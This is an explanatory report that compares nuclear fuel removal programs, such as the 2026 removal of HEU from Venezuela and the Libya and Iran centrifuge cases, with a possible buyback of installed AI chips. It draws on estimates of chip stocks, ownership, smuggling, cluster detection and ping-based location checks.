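# Where nuclear material removal fails as a model for AI chip buybacks

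## What did nuclear removal programs do, and what would an AI chip buyback do?

Nuclear material removal programs take uranium and plutonium that could be used in a weapon away from the places that hold them, usually research sites. They move the material to a more secure country or make it unusable for weapons on site. The United States has run such programs since the 1990s with Russia, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites) and dozens of host governments. In an AI chip buyback, a government or an international body would pay the owners of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, to hand them over for destruction, storage or supervised use. Both approaches target existing stocks, which a ban on new supply would not remove.

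### Weapons-usable material at research sites

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to below 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), which can fuel a reactor but cannot be used directly in a weapon. At 20% or above, it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). The 20% line is a convention, and material just above it is poorly suited to bombs. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to more than 90% (The Financial News, 2026). Plutonium forms inside a reactor when the common isotope U-238 absorbs neutrons. Once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel, it needs no enrichment, so the removal programs pursued separated plutonium as well as HEU.

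Civilian institutes came to hold such material because their reactors ran on it. Most research reactors of the 1960s and 1970s needed HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*, and most of the fuel came from Russia and the United States. The suppliers were promoting peaceful nuclear science, the United States through its Atoms for Peace program, but decades later the fuel looked like a theft risk.

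Removal programs sent some fuel back to the country that had supplied it and some to a third country willing to take it. They also downblended HEU, diluting it into LEU. If a reactor was still needed, engineers often converted it to LEU fuel so that its operator no longer needed the HEU that was removed.

### The Venezuelan removal of 2026

Venezuela was the most recent country to give up its HEU. Its only research reactor, RV-1, was at the Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research, a state institute about 15 km from Caracas. RV-1 ran on American and British fuel for three decades and shut down in 1991. The uranium was surplus from then on, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), the branch of the US Department of Energy that leads American removals.

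The United States had removed part of the fuel long before. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) lists 56 American-origin spent assemblies (bundles of used fuel), 54 removed in October 1998 and two in November 1999. The British fuel stayed in Venezuela for another quarter of a century.

US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, which reopened the question of removal. The following month, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Venezuela and raised it with the new government. Neither NNSA nor World Nuclear News mentions any payment to Venezuela.

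Next, a team led by the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a government nuclear complex in South Carolina, assessed the reactor in March and inventoried its contents. DOE Office of Environmental Management's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) lists 20 assemblies of British origin, two American fuel plates and six coupons (small sample pieces). Together they held 13.5 kg of uranium, enriched to just above 20%. The team also checked which equipment it would need, whether the cask would fit, and what the regulators of both countries required. Meanwhile, staff at Savannah River restarted maintenance work and retrained operators to receive the shipment.

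According to MercoPress (2026), a South American news agency, workers packed the fuel between 18 and 29 April. They loaded it into a single spent-fuel cask, a heavily shielded container that the United States had supplied. Contractor staff surveyed the cask for radiation and checked that its paperwork met the conditions for acceptance at Savannah River. Throughout, the IAEA continued its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that no material has gone missing.

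A convoy guarded by the Venezuelan military then drove the cask about 160 km to Puerto Cabello, where a specialised ship from the British firm Nuclear Transport Solutions took it aboard. Because a British company was moving the uranium, Britain's nuclear regulator had to assess the security plan and approve the shipment (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *ONR security inspectors oversee uranium nuclear fuel transportation*, 2026). The ship reached the United States in early May. Specialists surveyed the cask again at the port of Charleston before it went overland to Savannah River, where it is stored in the site's L Area. The site's chemical separation plant, H Canyon, will recover the uranium and turn it into LEU for a new generation of reactors.

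The fuel left the reactor less than six weeks after the team's first visit. NNSA says such work normally takes years, and Uzbekistan is a more typical case. It took eight shipments between 2004 and 2015 to remove all of the country's HEU. The last shipment carried only 5 kg, but it was liquid spent fuel and had to travel by air, which nobody had done before. The NNSA announcement, published in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*, describes a multi-year effort by the United States, Uzbekistan, Russia and the IAEA.

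Venezuela was an easy case in other ways too. The institute gave up fuel it had not used for 35 years, so no research stopped. The quantity was also small. The 2015 announcement equated 2,200 kg of HEU with 88 nuclear weapons, or 25 kg per weapon. At that rate, RV-1 held about half a weapon's worth, and even that is an overestimate because the fuel was enriched to barely 20%. The main benefit was that there was one fewer country where such material needed guarding.

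### The scale of the nuclear effort

NNSA says that since 1996 it and its predecessor offices have removed, or confirmed the disposition of, more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries. Some of the material whose disposition they confirmed may never have crossed a border. A solid block of uranium metal weighing 7,350 kg would take up less than half a cubic metre.

The IAEA keeps a separate tally of HEU alone, which World Nuclear News reports as more than 6,930 kg returned to its country of origin or otherwise dealt with. This figure appears alongside a count of 111 research reactors and medical isotope plants that have converted to LEU or shut permanently. The HEU weight overlaps heavily with the weight in the other tally, so adding them would count much of the same uranium twice.

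A third measure is the number of countries that have got rid of all their HEU or separated plutonium. *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, puts it at 25 over the past two decades. A country that gave up a few kilograms counts the same as one that gave up hundreds. In 2015 NNSA had already claimed a higher total, 28 countries plus Taiwan, but it was counting places that had become free of HEU in partnership with NNSA, probably over a longer period.

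The work is unfinished whichever count is used. Weapons-usable material remains in 24 countries, and Venezuela was the first country in eight years to remove all its civilian HEU. According to NTI, Venezuela had not been publicly known to have any, so the public list was incomplete even in a field with international inspectors.

### AI chips and the installed base

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. The installed base is all the AI chips that have been sold and still work, wherever they are.

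Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, a bare count of chips says little about computing power. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does it this way:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and chips in real use can fall short of them. H100-equivalents measure computing power roughly as kilograms measure uranium, though kilograms are much easier to verify.

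The world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times report that cited Epoch AI and was quoted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI estimates that this stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that quarterly additions to it have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months.

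These numbers are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports, with uncertainty ranges that mostly span a factor of two. They count chips delivered by five large designers, including any that owners have since retired. Epoch AI thinks the retired chips make little difference, since AI hardware generally lasts several years and many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still running. NNSA can give its total in kilograms because its own teams handled or confirmed the material, but nobody has inspected installed AI chips in that way.

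### Four choices that define a buyback

"Buyback" can describe very different programs, depending on which chips the buyer wants, who sells them, at what price, and what happens to them afterwards.

Choosing which chips to buy is partly a technical question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, starts from a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold may refer to total operations or to operations per second, and the agreement then has to name the chip types that count toward it. The study covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether a violator could also use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. A buyer would face the same open question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop the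 building of AI far more capable than people, sets its threshold at clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, which is low because sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers.

A buyback program might approach a handful of giant firms or thousands of small holders. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Universities and startups own small lots. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering them tax incentives or infrastructure support in return for moving their chips into large data centers. This is close to a buyback because the government pays to change where chips are, but the owners keep the chips.

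The buyback price could be based on what the owner originally paid for the chip, what it would sell for second-hand today, or what the owner would have earned from it over the rest of its life. These amounts may differ widely for a working chip.

After the sale, the buyer could destroy the chips, store them, or run them under supervision. All three options require monitoring. The draft treaty forbids its parties to destroy AI chips without oversight and requires at least 14 days' notice before any transfer. These rules are probably meant to stop a party from reporting chips as scrapped while running them elsewhere.

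### Why anyone would want one

Governments have so far tried to control AI chips mainly at the point of sale, but sales rules do nothing about chips that have already arrived. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked H20 exports in April 2025, then agreed by August to let them resume in exchange for a share of the revenue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Neither decision affected the H20s that Chinese companies had already bought. President Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "an old chip that China already has" (S&P Global, 2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers that two other models designed around the export rules, Nvidia's H800 and AMD's MI308X, also went overwhelmingly to firms based in China. Its estimates leave out smuggled chips.

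Technical safeguards run into the same difficulty. A government can require makers to build location checks into future chips, but existing chips lack sophisticated mechanisms of this kind, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments start tracking them by other means. The draft treaty would go further by requiring its parties to locate, inventory and consolidate their covered clusters within 120 days. A buyback would pay owners for the same hardware, which might appeal to a government that lacks the power to compel them or would rather not use it.

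Whether the nuclear programs are a sound model for a chip buyback depends on four differences. Removal teams went to a limited number of known sites, but there are millions of AI chips. Chips are outclassed by newer models within a few years, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A typical AI chip is productive equipment that its owner bought to use, unlike the fuel at RV-1, which had been idle since 1991. Most AI chips also belong to companies, while the Venezuelan uranium belonged to a state institute whose government could decide to give it up.

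## Are AI chips more like uranium or like the machines that enrich it?

Researchers first compared AI chips with nuclear technology to learn whether governments could track and restrict chips as they do uranium, not to study buybacks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix that treats chips as the counterpart of uranium, because each is a scarce physical input to a powerful technology. A footnote to the appendix suggests comparing the chip to the centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. That comparison is a better guide for a buyback, because a chip is also a machine that makes something, and removing it leaves behind whatever it has already made.

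### The compute–uranium analogy

The appendix compares the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Mines and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium (LEU or HEU). For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that is below or above some level of capability. Every step in both processes is slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor it. Both products have safe and harmful uses. The quality of both inputs can be measured numerically, for example by uranium's enrichment level or a chip's operations per watt.

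Sastry and colleagues find the analogy encouraging because governments have more or less managed nuclear risks for decades. Much of that work is accounting, in which states record who makes nuclear material, where it goes and how it is used, and inspectors check the records. Sastry and colleagues suggest keeping similar records for chips, from the factory to the data center. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states with common trade rules, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

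The paper also gives reasons for caution. Chips are not radioactive, so the instruments that detect uranium at borders and during inspections cannot find them. Nuclear controls grew piecemeal out of crises over several decades, and states still fight over them. The most important limit for a buyback is that a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Anyone with the hardware to run the model can then use it without the cost of training it. The paper finds no obvious nuclear parallel to this.

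### The chip as a centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier U-238 drifts outward, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so enrichment plants connect thousands of them in groups called cascades. AI training also spreads work over thousands of connected machines, but they process data, which is the counterpart of the uranium. The footnote therefore compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant.

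Removing HEU takes away a finished weapons ingredient. Removing a centrifuge only slows the production of more. Nuclear analysts measure this effect as breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Training has a rough equivalent:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains)

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, then 10,000 chips would need about 58 days. If a buyer took away half of them, the rest could still train the same model in about 116 days, so the sale would only delay it by about two months.

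On this reading, the closest precedents for a chip buyback are cases where states gave up enrichment equipment. Libya and Iran both did so, with very different results.

### Libya, 2004

Libya secretly bought centrifuge technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear know-how abroad. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists what arrived. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a newer type, the L-2, whose parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. These deliveries included no rotating parts, so they did not contain everything needed for even one machine. Libyan technicians started connecting L-1 machines in cascades of 9, 19 and 64 but finished none, and Libya never enriched any uranium.

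In October 2003, Germany and Italy intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. That December, Muammar Qaddafi's government announced that it would give up its weapons programs. A joint American and British team flew out the most sensitive items in late January 2004, according to *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham* (2004). The cargo weighed 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes) and included centrifuge equipment, uranium hexafluoride and nuclear weapon designs. It went to the US nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

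That was less than 5% of the total by weight. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes how the rest left by sea in March. Libyan drivers brought 55 truckloads to the docks in Tripoli, and the team had eight days to load about 1,000 tons onto an American cargo ship. The cargo included more centrifuge parts and 38 tons of a special high-strength steel, but also five Scud missiles with their launchers, so only part of the weight was related to enrichment. Even so, this shipload weighed more than a hundred times as much as all the HEU and plutonium in NNSA's tally since 1996.

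Libya's case shows that a state can hand over all its enrichment machines within months of deciding to. But Libya had depended on foreign suppliers for the parts, and its machines had never produced enriched uranium, so it lost no output by giving them up. Most AI chips in a data center, by contrast, are already running, and many have helped to train models.

### Iran, 2015 to 2026

Iran had a working enrichment industry when it signed a nuclear deal with six world powers in July 2015. Under the deal, it agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would continue enriching uranium. These figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, which also reports that none of the centrifuges in an early batch Iran dismantled had been enriching uranium.

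Under the nuclear deal, the number of centrifuges installed in Iran fell by about two thirds, but the number running fell by only half. The Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* puts the number enriching uranium before the deal at about 10,200. Owners in a chip buyback would also have reason to offer idle or outdated hardware first, so a buyer who counted chips could overstate the reduction in active computing capacity.

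The dismantled centrifuges stayed in Iran, which stored more than 13,000 of them under IAEA seal at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Under the deal, Iran had to replace broken machines from this sealed stock while inspectors watched, and it could not build new ones until the stock ran out. Inspectors were to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years. In return, Iran got sanctions relief as part of a wider bargain that also covered its uranium, so nobody set a price for a centrifuge.

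The arrangement depended on Iran's continued consent, and it did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments in May 2019 and had dropped them all by February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). In June 2022, Iran removed the agency's surveillance equipment. The agency says it can never restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran has made since.

Iran later installed more centrifuges than it had before, and better ones. The news outlet Iran International reported an outside estimate of about 22,000 installed centrifuges in 2025, including some 14,700 advanced ones. The Arms Control Association says an early advanced model, the IR-2M, is three to five times as efficient as the first generation. If each advanced machine did only three times the work of an old one, Iran's capacity more than doubled between 2013 and 2025, while the number of machines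 grew by only about 15%.

Israel and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging them, but it is still unclear how many centrifuges Iran has. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, noted that the IAEA could not report on the centrifuges' status. Iran has still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

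Iran's case is closer to a chip buyback than Libya's, because Iran was using its machines and could build more. The deal limited Iran's capacity for a few years because it combined storage with factory inspections and a cap on machines. A buyer who only put existing chips into storage would not limit the production of new ones, and if the chips stayed in the seller's country, its government could later seize them.

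### Why models outlast the chips that made them

Enriched uranium also outlasts its centrifuges, which is why the Iran deal had to cover both. But a government that hands over a kilogram of uranium has a kilogram less, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost and keep in another country. A buyer who takes every chip used in training may therefore leave the model untouched. Running one copy also takes far less computing power than training did, and it can be done on different chips.

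Nuclear know-how can also spread as files. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including material on centrifuges and weapon design, existed in electronic form. Other copies could therefore have remained after Libya's set of designs was taken to Tennessee. However, a state with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, and Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which design information alone was not enough. Published model weights are more dangerous in this respect because they are the finished product. Sastry and colleagues argue that a person with moderate expertise could use them to avoid the large computing needs of training.

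Kimi, a Chinese model that performs close to the best in the world, is a recent example. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported in July that developers would soon be able to download its weights. After they do, buying back the chips that trained Kimi would not remove those copies.

AI chips also differ from centrifuges because they both train models and run them, whereas a centrifuge has no part in using the uranium it enriches. The owner of a very large model still needs several chips to run one copy, and many more to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies at once. Buying chips could therefore limit how widely people use an existing model, even though it cannot delete the model. Removing centrifuges cannot limit the use of uranium that has already been enriched, so the uranium analogy obscures this advantage of a buyback.

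### How others have used the analogy

Most writers who draw on nuclear history want to borrow its inspections or trade rules. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. He reviewed nuclear treaty verification and found that the strongest systems had no known major failures, though weaker early ones had repeatedly missed secret facilities. He concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data. He also wants governments to start with a limited inspection system and expand it later.

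Belfield applies the analogy to trade by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An international agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. A chip registry and random audits would support the ban. The threat of losing imports gives governments a reason to cooperate as long as they want more chips, but it offers much less leverage over a country that already has enough.

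*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 technical mechanisms by whether they monitor chips, verify claims about them or enforce limits on them. It adopts the IAEA's security standard that hardware should reveal tampering, since no design can be expected to prevent all of it. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new hardware would take another four years to spread widely. Until then, most installed chips would lack these mechanisms.

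The best-known critic of the analogy is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that computing power resembles enriched uranium, which the United States would not send to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said Nvidia's product is "a chip that [the Chinese] can make themselves". He added that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel replied that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are short of computing power.

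Huang was arguing against export limits that cost his company sales, but both of his objections are relevant to buybacks. Chips have far more uses than HEU, and Sastry and colleagues concede much the same about the models trained on them. His point about domestic production weakens the comparison to uranium from a foreign supplier, but it fits the comparison to centrifuges well, since Iran also built its own.

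### Has anyone proposed buying chips back?

A brief search of research papers and the web found no explicit proposal to buy back AI chips that are already installed, though a less visible one may exist. The proposals that address installed chips rely on tracking or moving them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, urges states to identify existing stockpiles at home and abroad. It also proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them access over the internet instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers.

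*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further but also does not involve buying the chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place if engineers can add adequate security and monitoring. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them into a manageable number of shared sites.

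The closest thing to a buyback is the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe as one possible way to control the pace of AI progress. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' newest chips at fair market value, then resell them or rent out their computing power, quickly or slowly depending on how well society was coping. In one example, if the reserve judged progress somewhat too fast, it would deliver half of the chips customers had ordered over the previous six months and keep the other half for at least six more months.

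Such a reserve would buy chips, as a buyback would, but from the manufacturers before anyone had installed them. The authors say it would not affect access to existing computing power. It would need a lot of money at the start and would probably raise chip prices by adding to demand. The chips would also lose value in storage as newer ones appeared, so the authors suggest that the reserve could recover some of its costs by letting customers use them for less risky work.

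## Can the chips be found and counted as reactor fuel was?

A buyer of installed chips has to know which chips exist, where they are and who holds them. Nuclear removal teams could usually start from an inventory, such as Venezuela's, which listed 28 items. No authority keeps a list of the world's AI chips, which number about 20 million.

### How inspectors account for reactor fuel

Only a few hundred civilian sites ever held HEU, and the 111 reactors and isotope plants that have converted or closed make up a substantial share of them. Most countries have safeguards agreements with the IAEA that require them to declare their nuclear material and report changes to it.

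Each fuel assembly has a serial number, and its manufacturer records its uranium content and enrichment. During an inspection, IAEA staff compare the operator's ledger with the country's declaration, count the assemblies and read the serial numbers. They also test a sample with instruments, in case someone has swapped the uranium for another material. U-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy, so a detector placed against fresh fuel can confirm the enrichment. If a container will stay closed for a while, the inspectors attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. They aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of HEU within a month if the HEU is fresh, and within three months if it is in spent fuel.

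The books then have to balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The number of fuel assemblies at a reactor should match its records exactly. At a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, the measured amount rarely matches the records because every measurement has some error, so inspectors ask whether the difference is too large for such errors to explain.

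The benchmark for a worrying gap is the significant quantity, the amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For HEU, it is 25 kg of U-235, not of total uranium. The 13.5 kg of Venezuelan uranium contained about 2.7 kg of U-235, or 11% of a significant quantity.

AI chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, which should make them as simple to count as fuel assemblies, but their owners have no general duty to declare them. No fixed number of chips corresponds to a significant quantity of nuclear material, because a small cluster can do the same calculation as a large one if it runs for longer.

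### Who holds the installed base

The nearest thing to a world inventory of AI chips is the sales-based estimate by Epoch AI, which also allocates the chips to owners.

The total has risen with each release. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the January figure, along with an estimate that the hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the stock at 21.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The July 2026 figure of about 20 million counts chips rather than H100-equivalents. Since the stock kept growing in 2026, its computing power in July must have been well above 20 million H100-equivalents.

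Ownership is increasingly concentrated. The five largest American cloud companies raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPU chips accounted for almost 4 million of those. Chinese firms owned just over 5% of the total.

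*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%. This Chinese share is not directly comparable with the one in the ownership figures, because the dataset covers only known supercomputers and is older.

Epoch AI assigns chip ownership without strict legal criteria. A buyer would need to be more exact, because several companies can have a stake in the same chips. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and leases them to OpenAI, while Crusoe built the site and acts as landlord. This example is from State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), which lists Nvidia chips by site as of 1 October 2026.

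The largest site on that list is Colossus 2, run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 550,000 chips installed. The older Colossus 1 has 230,000. Together they hold about 4% of the world's 20 million chips. The smallest sites on the list include university and national computing centers, such as Berzelius in Sweden, with 752 older A100 chips, and Gadi in Australia, with 16. The list is incomplete because large cloud companies do not disclose chip counts for many of their services.

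### How detection changes with cluster size

The concentration of chips is the best reason to think that their number matters less than it seems. If most of them are in a few hundred huge buildings, the problem resembles the nuclear one more closely. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*, write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. Such buildings are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat.

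The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, worked out how this advantage shrinks with cluster size. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An appendix rates eleven ways of finding chips, from satellites to sting operations, for clusters of different sizes. The table gives two of these ratings for a government searching its own territory and adds power figures calculated at 700 watts per chip.

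| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline to register | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
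| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 32 years | Never | Not useful | Not useful |

These times hold only if every chip runs close to its peak rate, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 might plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, reaching the limit would take two and a half times as long, and 100 chips would need most of a year.

Below about 1,000 chips, investigators can no longer rely on physical signs. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. MIRI still rates mandatory reporting as very useful at that size, and expects black-market monitoring and sting operations to help most with small clusters. These methods depend on owners reporting honestly or on other people exposing them. MIRI considers sting operations useless at every size for a government checking on another country, because they would violate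 sovereignty.

The ratings and deadlines are MIRI's judgments, and nobody has tested them in a real search. The timetable also assumes that governments began tracking large clusters before the agreement took effect and are cooperating with one another. MIRI expects that authorities could quickly register most of the world's chips, based on a statistical curve fitted to supercomputer data. Such data can provide little information about deliberately hidden clusters.

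One of the eleven methods is to pay for the chips. The treaty's articles leave chips with their owners, but under the appendix governments could buy them outright and place them in monitored facilities. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. MIRI has therefore proposed a buyback of installed chips, though it spends only a paragraph on the idea. It rates payment as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 chips, somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and of no use for larger ones.

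In a nuclear removal, the team knows what it is collecting before it arrives. With an open offer to buy chips, the government would learn of some owners only when they came forward to sell. The offer would work best on startups and universities with spare hardware, and worst on anyone who wanted to keep chips secretly.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Sales records show where a chip went first, but it may have moved since. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips there in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview about a new report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

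The number is consistent with the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of them were newer and more powerful than the H100, so their combined computing power equaled that of 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of computing power and blended them. One starts from chips that went missing outside China. The researchers listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They marked this down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then they scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

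smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each chip in a known case therefore represents ten smuggled chips at the 10% rate and 1.25 at the 80% rate. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

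Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on the list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. Most of the allegations on the list have not yet been proven in court.

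The other estimate starts from the grey market inside China. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors were active in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that each usually sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplies the number of vendors by the sales per vendor and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The market estimate's main assumptions also come from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but its main assumptions are from the same study. An error in those assumptions would affect every estimate that uses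 them.

A missing 3% is modest for the world as a whole, but the median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's ownership figure of just over 5% for Chinese firms excludes smuggled chips. Including them would raise it to roughly 8%.

Still, the Chinese government could probably find many of the chips that have vanished from Nvidia's records if it wanted to. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so owners have less reason to hide them from their own government than from the American one. An American buyer acting alone could not find many of them, and owners might suspect that an offer from Washington was a trap.

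### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification is meant to show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. The CSET report, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways of doing it: visits by inspectors, chips mailed in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. They looked for methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only visits by inspectors and a form of geolocation that uses pings qualified. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to get a reply.

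A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the response. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is at most 100 km from that server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. Network delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to prove that the reply comes from that chip. If someone extracts the key, a computer in an approved location can reply in the chip's place.

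The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious result.

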